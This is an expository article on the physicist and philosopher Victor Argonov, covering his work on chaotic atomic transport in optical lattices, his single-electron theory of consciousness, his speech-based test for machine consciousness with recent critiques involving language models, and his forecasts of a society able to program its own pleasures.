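# Victor Argonov: physicist, philosopher of mind and composer

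## Physics career in Vladivostok and first work on consciousness

Victor (also spelled Viktor) Yuryevich Argonov is a Russian physicist, philosopher of mind and composer, born in Vladivostok on 25 April 1979 according to Wikimedia Commons' *Category:Viktor Argonov*. His physics research concerns cold atoms moving in laser light. In philosophy, he proposed a test for machine consciousness in papers of 2011 and 2014, and forecast what people will do once they can edit their own pleasures in papers of 2008 and 2014. He has also composed electronic music, including operas, under the names Complex Numbers and Viktor Argonov Project.

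Most of the dates for Argonov's scientific career come from the bylines of papers. In *Synchronization and bifurcations of internal and external degrees of freedom* (2004), Argonov and Prants gave their address as the V. I. Il'ichev Pacific Oceanological Institute, a Russian Academy of Sciences institute in Vladivostok. Argonov listed the same institute in *Neural Correlate of Consciousness in a Single Electron* (2012). The bylines do not show where Argonov studied, which degrees followed, or where Argonov has worked since 2014, so this report cannot give those details.

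Argonov and Sergey Prants, the co-author of most of the atom papers, both worked in the Laboratory of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems at the Pacific Oceanological Institute, where Prants is a professor. The study of chaos links atomic physics to the oceanological institute, which otherwise looks like an odd home for it. The institute lists Prants's fields as running from ocean and atmospheric physics to quantum and atom optics, and includes Hamiltonian chaos (chaos in systems that lose no energy) among the research topics.

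### Atoms in a standing wave

When a laser beam hits a mirror and returns along its own path, the two overlapping beams form a standing wave. The light oscillates in place, strongly at some points (antinodes) and not at all at others (nodes). This pattern acts on an atom like a row of hills and wells, each about a micron across, which physicists call an optical lattice. The atom's internal state determines which parts are hills and which are wells. Light turns the atom into a tiny oscillating electric dipole, and the direction in which the field pushes it depends on whether the dipole swings in step with the field or against it.

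In 2007 Argonov and Prants, in *Theory of chaotic atomic transport in an optical lattice*, wrote this down for the simplest possible atom, one with a single lower and a single upper energy state:

$$\dot x=\omega_r p,\qquad \dot p=-u\sin x,$$

$$\dot u=\Delta v,\qquad \dot v=-\Delta u+2z\cos x,\qquad \dot z=-2v\cos x.$$

A dot means rate of change. The first line describes the atom's motion by ordinary mechanics, with position $x$ and momentum $p$, measured in units of one photon's momentum. The second line describes the inside of the atom: $u$ is the part of the dipole that oscillates in step with the light, $v$ is the part a quarter-cycle off, and $z$ is the balance between the two energy states, from −1 (all lower) to +1 (all upper). The two lines are coupled because $u$ sets the force on the atom, and the atom's position sets how strongly the light drives its internal state.

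The system has two control parameters. The detuning $\Delta$ is the gap between the laser's frequency and the frequency the atom naturally absorbs. The recoil frequency $\omega_r$ measures how strongly a single photon's kick affects an atom of a given mass. Argonov and Prants divide both by the Rabi frequency, the rate at which the light cycles the atom between its two states. They keep $\omega_r$ at $10^{-5}$ in every simulation and vary the detuning and the starting conditions.

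At zero detuning, the motion is not chaotic. $u$ stays constant, and the atom behaves like a pendulum, either swinging back and forth in one well or passing over every hill, depending on its energy. With a slight detuning, $u$ begins to change. Between nodes it fluctuates only slightly, because the internal state oscillates too fast to move it far. Near a node, the light fades, those oscillations slow down, and $u$ jumps suddenly.

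The jumps decide where the atom goes. Its total energy,

$$H=\tfrac{1}{2}\omega_r p^2-u\cos x-\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta z,$$

stays fixed, while the height of the next hill depends on the latest value of $u$, which always lies between −1 and 1. An atom with $H$ above 1 clears any hill. An atom with $H$ below 0 cannot reach even the nearest node. Between those limits, $0<H<1$, the same atom may pass one hill and turn back at the next, and this is the condition Argonov and Prants give for chaotic wandering off resonance.

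The equations contain no random term. The unpredictability comes from the size of each jump, which depends on the sine of an angle close to $2/(\omega_r p)$. For an atom carrying 300 photon momenta, that angle is about 667 radians, and a one per cent change in momentum shifts it by more than a full turn. Two atoms that start almost identically therefore soon make quite different jumps. As a shortcut for deriving the statistics, Argonov and Prants later replace the angle with a random one, then check the result against the original deterministic equations.

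In one of their runs, a atom starts in its lower state at $x=0$ with a momentum of 300 photon momenta, which for caesium is a speed of about one metre per second. The detuning is −0.05. These values give $H=0.425$, well inside the window, and the computed path alternates between rocking in wells and flying over hills. In theory, for jumps this large, the chance of turning back after any one node is $\arccos(H)/\pi$, or about 36 per cent, so the atom has roughly a 1 per cent chance of flying past ten nodes in a row.

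Closer to resonance, the jumps shrink and long flights become less rare. At a detuning of −0.001 and $H=0.724$, the probability of a flight falls as its length to the power −1.5 up to about 55 nodes, and the steep exponential decline begins only at around 3,000 nodes. While the power law holds, a single flight can account for most of the distance an atom covers, a pattern physicists call a Lévy flight.

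The system also contains a fractal. In simulations, Argonov and Prants released atoms one at a time from the same point, changing only the detuning, and timed how long each took to leave a short stretch of the lattice. The plot of exit times alternates between smooth and tangled sections, and magnifying a tangled section reveals more of both. In theory, some atoms never leave, even though they have enough energy to. In a 2003 paper, the pair had already calculated a non-integer dimension for a similar structure.

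The 2007 paper compares its formulas with numerical solutions of its own equations. The good agreement supports the mathematics but is little evidence of how real atoms would behave. The model's largest omission is spontaneous emission, the random release of photons by excited atoms, which no experiment can avoid. Argonov and Prants acknowledge this omission. They argue that a kick of one photon momentum can matter even to an atom carrying several hundred, because the atom's momentum is zero when it turns around, and a small kick at that moment can change its course. They call the effect on flights and trappings an open question.

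Experimenters had by then seen Lévy flights of a single ion in an optical lattice. This does not confirm the theory, because random photon recoils alone can produce such flights. A test would have to separate the effect of recoils from the irregularity the theory predicts, and the 2007 paper reports no such test.

An earlier paper by Argonov and Prants, *Synchronization of internal and external degrees of freedom of atoms*, came closer to predicting something an experimenter could look for. They added energy loss to the model and found that the atom's motion and its internal oscillation can lock into a common rhythm, like two pendulum clocks on one wall. The light from such atoms should then show evenly spaced side frequencies, and the spacing would reveal the rhythm's period. As the laser gets stronger, the rhythm goes through a series of changes and ends in chaos, which would smear out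 the spectrum. However, the model treats emission as a smooth loss of energy, whereas a real atom emits light in abrupt, random events. When Argonov and Prants added weak noise to the model, the simplest rhythms survived but the fine detail was lost.

Argonov's later physics papers stay close to these questions, judging by their titles. His page on Math-Net.Ru, a Russian index of scientific journals (*Аргонов Виктор Юрьевич*), lists a 2008 letter with Prants on signs of chaos in atoms that lose energy. It also lists two letters by Argonov alone, one from 2009 on the spreading of atomic wave packets and one from 2013 on trapping atoms of selected velocities.

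### Consciousness in a single electron

Those dates show that Argonov kept working in physics after he took up philosophy. His first article on pleasure appeared in the same year as the 2008 letter, and the single-electron paper came out a year before the last one. He gives no personal reason in the papers for taking up the subject. Wikimedia Commons has two recorded interviews with him, from 2015 and February 2020, each about two hours long.

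Argonov uses several common terms in narrow senses. He uses "consciousness" to mean the totality of a creature's subjective phenomena, such as sensations, thoughts and acts of will, not its intelligence. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks to the person who sees it. Neuroscientists often use "neural correlate" for any brain activity that accompanies an experience, but Argonov reserves the term for a physical state that carries complete information about the experience, so that any difference in what a person feels corresponds to a difference in that state. He defines materialism as the doctrine that every subjective phenomenon has a neural correlate in this sense, and dualism as the denial of that doctrine.

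In the 2012 paper, published in *NeuroQuantology*, Argonov looks for a correlate that could explain why experience is unified. A person sees, hears and remembers many things at once, yet one observer seems to have all these experiences, and the same observer seems to persist from day to day. Descartes concluded that the observer could not be physical, because every physical thing has parts. Argonov replies that physics has since found elementary particles, which have no parts. The brain as a whole is still divisible, and surgeons have nearly divided it by separating the hemispheres to treat epilepsy. Some patients then behave as if they had two minds, one controlling speech and the right hand, the other the left hand. Philosophers disagree about whether the operation splits a mind, exposes two that were there all along, or leaves a single one intact.

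Most theories explain the unity of consciousness by cooperation among many parts, and Argonov objects to each that anything made of parts can separate. Neurons that fire in synchrony are never perfectly synchronised. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed a collective quantum state spread through microtubules, the protein tubes that stiffen cells. This state would spread between cells through connections that, Hameroff accepts, largely close in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Argonov asks what happens to the person during that time.

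*Single-Neuron Theory of Consciousness*, which Sevush published in 2006, treats each neuron as separately conscious, so that one person's behaviour is the combined output of many minds with nearly the same experience. Because a neuron also has parts, Argonov goes down to the electron. He proposes that every electron in the universe has at least a primitive consciousness and feels its own quantum state. A few electrons in the brain, placed where sensory signals reach them and where they can influence a neuron's firing, would have a rich human experience. Argonov calls them "pontifical particles", after William James's nineteenth-century "pontifical cell". One brain may hold many of them, all having much the same experience and each believing it is the only one. Ordinary neural networks would still do nearly all the thinking.

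Argonov estimates how much information one electron could hold from the uncertainty principle, which ties the precision of an energy to the time over which it lasts. If 0.025 seconds is the shortest moment a person can tell apart, an electron's energy could have about $10^{12}$ distinguishable values. Picking one of them takes only about 40 bits, or five bytes, which is far too little for a visual scene. Argonov therefore supposes that the electron feels its whole wave function, the list of all the energies it might show on measurement together with their relative weights. A list with $10^{12}$ entries could hold at least $10^{12}$ bits.

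From this Argonov concludes that the wave function must be physically real and more than a tool for calculation. His argument shows what the hypothesis requires but gives no independent reason to believe it. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the claim that consciousness can be studied with objective methods, since no experiment can measure the complete wave function of a single electron.

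The account of how sensory information reaches the electron is even sketchier. Argonov suggests electrons in microtubules or in the ion channels of a neuron's membrane, the gates that let charged atoms through when the cell fires. An ion in a closed channel might register the pattern of charge across the membrane and pass it on. Argonov concedes that the mechanism is unclear, and that more than a century of research has found no place in the brain where all the senses come together. The atom papers use five equations to describe how the system changes over time, but this paper has no equation connecting what a person sees with what the electron does. Argonov says at the outset that the paper presents a hypothesis without rigorous proof and assumes that the unity of consciousness is real.

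### Tegmark's objection and the replies

The physicist Max Tegmark had already published a well-known calculation that challenged quantum theories of mind. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of two states at once, but contact with its surroundings rapidly destroys the effects that distinguish this from simply being in one state or the other. Physicists call this decoherence. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how long a neuron could stay in a superposition of firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions would have to be on both sides of the cell membrane at once, and collisions with neighbouring ions and water molecules would end that superposition in about $10^{-20}$ seconds. For a disturbance travelling along a microtubule, he found $10^{-13}$ seconds. Both times are far shorter than the hundredth of a second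 or more that a thought takes.

Defenders of the microtubule theory answered that Tegmark had calculated the wrong thing. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński gave up superpositions of firing neurons, which their theory did not need. For microtubules, they assumed displacements the size of an atomic nucleus instead of Tegmark's 24 nanometres, and treated the protein's charge differently. With these changes, they calculated that superpositions would last between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ seconds. To reach a tenth of a second, they also had to assume a protective gel around the microtubules. They objected that in Tegmark's formula cooling shortens the life of a superposition, the reverse of what experiments show, though *Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 paper, found a mistake in their own treatment of temperature. Henry Stapp, another quantum theorist of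 mind, argued in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000) that Tegmark's numbers do not count against his theory, because it relies on decoherence. According to *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019), the wider field has since become more open to quantum effects in living things, but this does not show that any of them produces experience.

Argonov cites Tegmark and replies that decoherence may put the conscious electrons out of sync, but each remains conscious. This answers the objection that the brain is too warm for one giant quantum state, since his account doesn't require one.

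It does not support the claim that a single electron can have rich experience, which is the point of the hypothesis. The figure of $10^{12}$ energy values assumes that the electron's state remains undisturbed for 0.025 seconds. With Tegmark's $10^{-13}$ seconds, the same formula gives about eight values. Tegmark's times are for ions and microtubules, so they do not apply directly to an electron bound in a molecule, but Argonov offers no estimate for the electron. A more serious problem is that decoherence entangles a particle with its surroundings, and an entangled electron has no wave function of its own to feel. Some of Argonov's suggested routes for sensory information rely on such entanglement.

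Tegmark also rejects the puzzle that the electron was meant to solve. A vibration on a guitar string belongs to the whole string, and no single atom holds it together. Tegmark suggests that thoughts are similar patterns in the brain's network. Hagan and colleagues reply that a string counts as one thing only because an observer finds it convenient to treat it that way, whereas a conscious subject exists whether or not anyone is observing it. Readers who are not persuaded by this reply have little reason to look to the electron as Argonov does, because his 2012 paper assumes the strong form of unity without defending it.

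Argonov reasons that if a self belongs to an electron, it outlives the body, though without memories and in a primitive form. Surgeons could replace the rest of the brain with electronics and the person would remain. Freezing would not destroy the self, and a future technology might move it to another body. These are long-standing hopes of transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to radically change human bodies and minds. Argonov's conclusions all depend on one particular electron staying the same electron over time. Standard quantum mechanics treats electrons as strictly interchangeable, and in a molecule with many of them there is no fact about which is which, so a surgeon could not identify the one to preserve.

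## A test for machine consciousness based on what machines say

Argonov's other approach to consciousness starts with speech, which experiments can easily record, unlike a self inside an electron. It first appeared in the abstract of a talk for *Toward a Science of Consciousness*, a conference that the Tucson-based Center for Consciousness Studies organised in Stockholm in May 2011. *Experimental Methods for Unraveling the Mind–Body Problem* (Argonov, 2014), published in the *Journal of Mind and Behavior*, expanded the idea into five studies. One of them is a test that could, on his assumptions, show that a machine is conscious.

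### Where talk about consciousness comes from

People say that red has a look no description can capture, and they write books about it. Argonov calls such speech and text "phenomenal judgments". The term covers only words, which an outsider can study, not private thoughts. Speaking and writing are physical events with causes, and Argonov thinks that finding those causes could settle much of the mind–body problem.

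Argonov credits Elitzur and Chalmers with noticing in the 1980s and 1990s how much this kind of talk matters. Valdman and Rudd went further and used it against epiphenomenalism, the view that an immaterial mind exists but does not control the body. If the mind does not control the body, it is hard to see how it could make anyone talk about it. Argonov thinks this goes too far, because a body could have learned to talk about consciousness from another source, such as a book. So he lists the possible sources and looks for experiments that block some of them.

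The list rests on four postulates, which he offers as common sense and does not try to prove. Under Postulate 1–1, a system cannot talk in detail about the problematic properties of consciousness (those that science cannot yet explain, such as qualia and the unity of experience) unless it has a source of knowledge about them. He ignores the chance that a random program might type out the works of Descartes. Under Postulate 1–2, there are only five sources:

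| Source | What lies behind the talk | What removes it in Study 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Neural correlates | The speaker describes a real feature of its own brain or circuits | Nothing |
| 2. Cognitive errors | The speaker describes a problem that does not exist | Nothing |
| 3. Immaterial influence | Something non-physical acts on the speaker's body | A deterministic computer |
| 4. Innate knowledge | The speaker started out with information that traces back to someone's consciousness | Restrictions on the builders |
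| 5. Outside sources | The speaker learned from books or conversation | Restrictions on the teachers |

The 2011 version had four sources, with no separate entry for error.

The other two postulates link the sources to theories of mind. Under Postulate 2–1, if Sources 1 and 2 alone can produce talk about all the known problematic properties, materialism is true. Under Postulate 2–2, if errors alone can produce such talk, eliminative materialism is true and the supposed mysteries of consciousness are not real.

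### Study 1, the machine that nobody taught philosophy

The test requires a deterministic machine that can learn and hold a conversation. Its program fixes every step, so if anything immaterial changed the computation, it would cause an error that engineers could find by checking the memory.

The builders must not give the machine any philosophical knowledge. They must also leave out models of other creatures, because a detailed model of a person could carry information about that person's consciousness. They must not design the machine to pass the test either. Argonov calls this perhaps the most important of the technical problems, since a machine built with the test in mind would contain its builders' knowledge of consciousness in a hidden form. Nobody may discuss philosophy with the machine while it is learning.

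If the machine nevertheless talks sensibly about every problematic property, only two explanations remain. If it is describing something real in its own workings, it has the physical state that Argonov's materialism requires, and it is conscious. Its talk also covers every property that dualists cite against materialism, which leaves them without an argument. If instead the machine is making errors, then by Postulate 2–2 the word "conscious" has no meaning, for people as well as machines. Argonov therefore concludes that the machine is conscious "if consciousness is not a senseless term".

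Failing the test would prove nothing. The machine might not be intelligent enough, or it might lack the vocabulary, which philosophers took centuries to develop. Consciousness might also depend on chemical or quantum processes that ordinary computers lack.

Some dualists could keep their view even if a machine passed Study 1. Argonov's definition of materialism leaves open whether mental and physical states are the same thing, so it allows for Chalmers's view that experience is non-physical but follows physical processes by fixed laws. *The mind-body problem and the irrationality of the brain's phenomenal judgements* (Isaev, 2023) explains that Chalmers accepts that a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person with no experience, would say everything the person says about consciousness. According to Chalmers, direct acquaintance with experience, which the zombie lacks, justifies the person's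 words. Isaev finds this unstable because if the zombie ever reasoned its way to the correct conclusion that it was purely physical, its conscious twin would have to reach the same conclusion and be wrong. This is a serious difficulty for Chalmers, but a machine that passed Study 1 would add little to Isaev's argument.

### The other four studies

In Study 2, the computer simulates a creature that some theory counts as conscious, down to its chemistry if the theory requires it. A pass would show that the creature is conscious, though not the computer. It could also support theories that Study 1 cannot, including Argonov's own single-electron hypothesis.

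Study 3 simulates a human being from the embryo onwards. If the simulated person grew up to behave normally and talk about consciousness, that would refute interactionism, the view that an immaterial mind causes at least some of what people do.

Study 4 examines what in real brains makes people talk about consciousness. If a brain feature resembled, say, the unity of experience and also caused people to talk about that unity, it would probably be the neural correlate of it. A cause without that resemblance would suggest that what people say is mistaken.

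Study 5 looks for quantum events in the brain that affect behaviour in ways known physics cannot explain. Finding such events and linking them to experiences with no neural correlate would support interactionism.

None of the five can confirm epiphenomenalism. Its defenders would have to explain how information about a mind that has no physical effects got into human speech. Argonov suggests that God could have arranged the whole history of the universe in advance, as Leibniz thought, or guided mutations so that DNA contained some philosophy. He calls both explanations "highly exotic".

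### Asking whether another machine sees red as blue

Argonov advises the operator to avoid words like "consciousness" and to begin with questions about qualia or religion. He says that even children often have religious hypotheses, and that he had them himself. The operator might ask whether the machine has ever thought that its life could continue after its body is destroyed, or whether another, identical computer could perceive red the way this one perceives blue. Argonov expects an unconscious machine to reply that "red is red" or that it does not understand. A conscious machine might say yes, and perhaps add that it had already thought about the problem.

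A language model will answer this question very well, but its answer is no evidence that it is conscious. Its training text includes centuries of philosophy and a large recent literature on this puzzle, so Source 5 is fully available to it. In *Probing for Qualia in AI systems*, Rivelli (2025) asked several models questions of this kind, including whether two people looking at a cherry have the same inner sensation of red. The models answered in terms of theories they had learned. Li and Zhang (2025), in *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine*, exclude models like GPT-4 from their version of the test for the same reason.

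Asking a model directly about its experience is no better, because the answer depends heavily on the prompt. In the experiments of *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reported "a faint hum of cognitive activity" in one condition and denied having any direct experience in another. An explicit mention of consciousness probably triggers a disclaimer the model learned in training. Researchers can also change the answer by altering the model's internal activity. For *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), they collected 3,096 exchanges in which a model either affirmed or denied being conscious. They averaged the model's internal activity over each group and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the resulting "consciousness vector" to the model's activity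 shifted what it claimed about itself. These results make what a model says about its own experience poor evidence either way. They don't prove that it has no experience, since a drug can also change what a person reports.

A machine that meets Argonov's conditions might have a camera and have learned its colour words from people pointing at things, without anyone ever suggesting to it that colours might look different to someone else. If it answered yes to the red-and-blue question, that alone would be weak evidence, because the question itself suggests the idea. The machine would also have to explain in its own words what the difference would be. It might say that it stores each colour as an internal code and that another machine could use its blue code for red things. By Argonov's rules, this looks like Source 1, a machine correctly describing its own workings. A sceptic would say it describes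 only how the machine stores data.

The question is also oddly worded. If materialism in Argonov's sense is true, two identical computers in the same state cannot see red differently, so "red is red" is the correct answer. Argonov only needs the machine to find the idea of such a difference intelligible, as people do, but his proof of materialism would still depend on the machine taking seriously a possibility that materialism rules out.

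### The robot with a soul, and talk that arises by error

In 2011 Argonov described a self-learning robot with an ordinary computer for a brain and worked out what it would come to say. He concluded that the robot was unconscious and that most of the "hard" problems of consciousness are in fact easy ones, which just describe the architecture of the robot's neural network. He later summarised the result by saying that the robot seems able to reach the ideas of a self, a soul and reincarnation, but not to understand the problem of qualia. Nobody built the robot, so this is Argonov's judgement of what his design would do.

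He also supposed at the time that qualia cannot exist in a classical digital machine. If he was right, qualia will never be the reason such a machine passes Study 1, and the study can only give an inconclusive result.

The robot also poses a problem for the test. If an unconscious machine can arrive at the idea of a soul because of how its network is built, perhaps a more intelligent one could arrive at qualia in the same way. Loosemore (2012), in *Human and Machine Consciousness as a Boundary Effect*, describes how. A powerful enough cognitive system can analyse most of its concepts into simpler ones, such as a chair into a seat and legs. When it tries this with the look of red, the analysis "bottoms out" because there are no simpler concepts to analyse it into. The system then declares that the look of red is real but indescribable, which is just what people say about qualia. Loosemore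 does not conclude that consciousness is an artefact, but the mechanism would produce the same statements either way.

In his appendix, Argonov answers a related objection, that a random program could print a short claim about consciousness, such as "consciousness is something whole". He replies that explaining what such a claim means takes a long discussion, which only a conscious or highly educated creature could manage. This is a good answer to the objection that a program could print the claim by chance, but it doesn't address Loosemore's mechanism, which would give the same answer every time and could generate a long defense of it.

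For systematic error, Argonov relies on Postulate 2–2, which holds that if errors can produce all the talk, there was nothing real to talk about. Illusionists such as Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett reason similarly, holding that there is no conscious experience, only a strong disposition to judge that there is. In *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism*, Maung (2023) objects that explaining how someone came to make a judgement does not show that it is false. Maung adds that a newborn presumably has experiences without making judgements about them.

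The objection is stronger against Postulate 2–2, because Argonov's evidence would come from a machine. The machine might talk about qualia by mistake, while people talk about them because they have them. In that case, passing the test would show neither that the machine is conscious nor that human consciousness is an illusion. Argonov's argument does not allow for this possibility.

Argonov appeals to simplicity. He writes that physicists have verified the conservation of energy mainly on Earth, yet accept it everywhere until they find evidence against it. He argues that materialism would deserve the same provisional acceptance once the known objections to it were removed. This is a sensible rule for choosing between theories that explain the same evidence. But someone in pain has evidence of it beyond what people say about pain, and a theory that explains only what people say doesn't account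 for that evidence.

### Keeping consciousness out of the training data

In 2014 Argonov thought the experiment was impossible because no machine had human-like intelligence. Machines can now hold the conversation it requires, but they learned to do so from human writing.

*Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) recounts a question that Sam Altman attributes to Ilya Sutskever: if a model's training data never mentioned consciousness, would something like consciousness still emerge? Šekrst tried out a small model trained mainly on Wikipedia, but the trial cannot answer the question because Wikipedia has articles about consciousness, the model cannot write new text, and the reported query was about survivors of the *Titanic*. Šekrst argues more usefully that deleting the word would not be enough, since every mention of feeling, thinking, understanding and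 perceiving would also have to go, and what remained would hardly be human knowledge.

Even ordinary sentences such as "It looks red to me" and "you can't know how much this hurts" are enough to cause the problem, because they already contain most of the philosophy. A model that learns to predict them also learns a good deal about the people who say them, which breaks Argonov's rule against models of other creatures. He saw that knowledge could enter unnoticed, and proposed searching the machine's memory logs to find the source of each judgement. That might expose a copied argument, but it is much harder to see how it would distinguish an idea the machine worked out for itself from one it derived from the grammar of "seems" and "feels".

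Rivelli, who does not cite Argonov, proposes an almost identical but automated test. Several models whose training data has been filtered to exclude discussion of qualia talk to one another. A "facilitator" model, trained the same way, steers them towards subjects like dreams, pain and colours. A "detector" model trained on the philosophy looks for anything equivalent to the hard problem, the question of why physical processes give rise to experience. Rivelli suggests, for example, 1,000 conversations of a million words each. He treats this as a thought experiment because the models of 2025 could not do the filtering. Better models might, but it may be impossible in principle because some areas of knowledge are so closely connected.

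Rivelli also replaces proof with probability. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the machine has qualia that affect its behaviour, and $E$ the event that it starts talking about them unprompted. Then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}.$$

The strength of a positive result depends mainly on $P(E\mid\neg H)$, the chance that a machine without qualia would talk this way. Suppose someone gives $H$ a 1 per cent chance beforehand and thinks that a machine with qualia would mention them half the time. A positive result raises the 1 per cent to 83 per cent if a machine without qualia would mention them once in a thousand trials, but only to 5 per cent if it would do so once in ten. Argonov's postulates in effect set $P(E\mid\neg H)$ to zero, and if Loosemore is right it could be close to one. Rivelli would estimate it from a control group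 of models trained on even less text. But nobody knows that those models lack qualia, so the estimate would assume part of what the test is meant to find out.

Li and Zhang defend the test by comparing experience to a hidden fact. One can find out whether someone has seen a rare coin by describing one side and asking about the other. Similarly, a machine that described the main features of consciousness, such as its unity and the impossibility of putting it into words, without having learned about them from anyone, would show that it knew them from its own experience. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a machine might deduce that some of its concepts have no further description, whereas nobody can deduce the back of a coin. In *A Sufficient Test of Conscious Machine*, they propose a procedure for language models in which researchers filter the training data, check that the model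 is intelligent enough, question it, and have experts compare its answers with those of an unfiltered model. They claim less for a pass than Argonov does, saying that it would justify the same confidence that people have in one another's consciousness.

The surest way to keep human ideas out is to use no human text at all. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) start from Moody's argument that a civilisation of zombies would never invent the concept of consciousness, which is closely related to Postulate 1–1. They gave two artificial agents seven meaningless symbols and a task that each could do only with information about the other's state. The agents learned to send messages about themselves. When the environment echoed their messages back, they also learned to detect an echo that differed from the intended message. Wu and Xiao do not claim that the agents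 feel anything. The agents come close to meeting Argonov's conditions, but they cannot take his test because seven symbols and ten-step episodes are too limited to express a question such as whether red might look blue to someone else. Language models can discuss such questions, but they do not meet his conditions because they are trained on human text.

The philosopher Susan Schneider's AI Consciousness Test, from the 2019 book *Artificial You*, is the well-known proposal most similar to Argonov's. Schneider would also cut the machine off from information about consciousness, then ask about things that conscious beings easily understand from their own experience, such as dreams and swapped colours. Passing would count as evidence of consciousness, but failing would not count as evidence against it. Unlike Argonov, Schneider does not try to settle the dispute between materialists and dualists.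 Li and Zhang object that a sophisticated unconscious system might still infer the right answers statistically.

Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem* raises a different difficulty, which is that no behaviour will ever convince people who think a well-designed machine could always fake consciousness. This applies equally to Argonov's test. Babic and Wilson argue that nobody is likely to be able to establish in the foreseeable future whether today's statistical models are conscious. Anyone who agrees with them will reject Postulate 1–1 whatever the machine says.

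## Forecasts of a society that can reprogram its desires

Argonov's test for machine consciousness depends on what causes people to talk about experience. In his work on pleasure, he thinks people and animals act deliberately in order to feel better, and from this he tries to work out what humanity will do once technology lets people choose what they enjoy.

Argonov presented the forecast in two papers. *Artificial Programming of Human Needs* (Argonov, 2008) appeared in the Russian journal *Voprosy Filosofii* (Problems of Philosophy). *The Pleasure Principle as a Tool for Scientific Forecasting of Human Self-Evolution* (Argonov, 2014), in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, restated the forecast's assumptions as postulates. Both papers discuss what he calls artificial programming of needs (in 2014, of "motivations"), which means deliberately setting which stimuli a person finds pleasant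 or unpleasant. Upbringing, propaganda and drugs already do this crudely. Argonov expects later methods to work directly on the brain and to be able to make almost anything enjoyable.

### Comfort and utility

Comfort, written $q$, measures how pleasant a state is, regardless of its cause. Positive values are pleasure and negative values are suffering. In 2008 Argonov doubted that anyone could measure comfort objectively. By 2014 he was treating it as a physical quantity in the brain, the neural correlate of pleasure.

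A very simple organism only tries to raise $q$ at the present moment. A creature that can predict events has more to consider, and Argonov describes it as maximising utility:

$$Q=\bar q\,T=\int_0^T q(t)\,dt,$$

where $T$ is the length of time over which the creature can plan and $\bar q$ is the average comfort it expects during that time.

Animals do not have to calculate this, because emotion guides their behavior. Argonov's example is a dog that sees food and immediately feels better, then notices a man with a rod standing beside the food. The dog now expects pain, which makes it afraid, and fear is itself unpleasant. It runs away to stop feeling afraid, which also protects its future.

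People can plan over their whole remaining lifetime, so they can have a reason to want to survive even when no danger has triggered an instinct. Living longer promises more utility if they expect the years ahead to be good on balance, and less if they expect them to be bad. Argonov therefore holds that the desire to survive depends on how well a person's other needs are met.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose comfort can't exceed 10. A 10-year life at comfort 9 has a utility of 90, while a 60-year life at comfort 5 has a utility of 300. If technology holds everyone at 10, a 60-year life has a utility of 600, and the only way to get more is to live longer.

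### Why people would not waste away at the button

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in the brains of rats and let the rats switch on the current. The rats kept switching it on and lost interest in food and sex. Many writers have feared that people would do the same. The futurist Michael Deering, whom Argonov quotes, asked "Who will be able to resist the temptation to wirehead?", meaning to stimulate one's own pleasure centres. Even V. Kosarev, a Russian writer who welcomed the programming of needs, wanted safeguards to stop people reaching their pleasure centres directly.

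Argonov thinks the danger would resolve itself. A person who lies in a stupor and neglects everything else has chosen the 90 over the 300. A person who comes out of the stupor now and then to eat lives like an ordinary addict and gets the pleasure only part of the time. Neither choice makes sense if programming can attach the same pleasure to useful work.

So only a harmless kind of stimulation that leaves people able to do other things could become common. Argonov calls this constant artificial stimulation, in which comfort stays high whatever the person does. He argues that people stimulated this way would not need alcohol, drugs or entertainment, and would do dull work without reluctance. The stimulation need not involve a button, since genetic changes might permanently switch off the mechanisms of discomfort.

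Argonov objects that constant pleasure would remove a sense people use to notice danger. People born unable to feel pain injure themselves without noticing, and someone who felt equally good in every situation could recognize danger only by reasoning. He therefore prefers a graded scheme, in which actions that help a person survive feel best and others feel less good, or bad. Average comfort would be slightly below the maximum, but people would live longer. He expects some people to choose constant stimulation anyway, and thinks it might dominate for a while because it is easier to build.

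A graded scheme is harder because it has to detect what the person is doing. Changing which foods taste good is comparatively simple. Rewarding a scientific discovery would require a device that can detect when someone has made one, and if the device reads the person's thoughts instead, the person can get the reward by imagining the discovery. The 2014 paper describes a wearable machine that gives pleasure during exercise or while a student revises for an exam. Argonov regards the remaining obstacles as technical.

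Constant stimulation has a deeper problem than the loss of a warning signal. If people are motivated by comfort, and nothing they do changes it, it is hard to see why they would do anything. In 2008 Argonov writes that such a person is happy and interested in survival. In 2014 he remarks in passing that people on permanent stimulation would have "no motivations for any activity". The second statement fits his theory better, and it removes much of the reassurance in the first. The graded scheme survives this objection, though only for people who adopt it before trying constant stimulation. Deering also asked whether anyone could switch the stimulation off after the first time. A calculation of lifetime utility shows why a sensible person would not start, but not whether someone who had started could stop.

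### Who does the programming

Argonov considers two extreme arrangements. In the liberal model, each person chooses their own needs. In the totalitarian model, the state programs all or most people, by force or before birth.

Under the liberal model, he expects people to put most of their effort into staying alive, through medicine, the fight against ageing, artificial bodies, and eventually protection from asteroids and the death of the Sun. The entertainment industry would disappear, and art made only to produce feelings might follow, since anyone could get as much feeling from the smell of grass. People would become more individualistic, because it is safer to enjoy things that depend only on oneself, and romantic love as it now exists would disappear early.

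They would also become cautious, because death would deprive them of more years of happiness. In the same invented units, a one-in-a-thousand risk of death lowers expected utility by 0.6 for someone at comfort 10 with 60 years left. With 10,000 years left, the same risk lowers it by 100, which equals ten years of perfect happiness. Some people would still choose dangerous desires, and Argonov expects laws against the worst of these desires.

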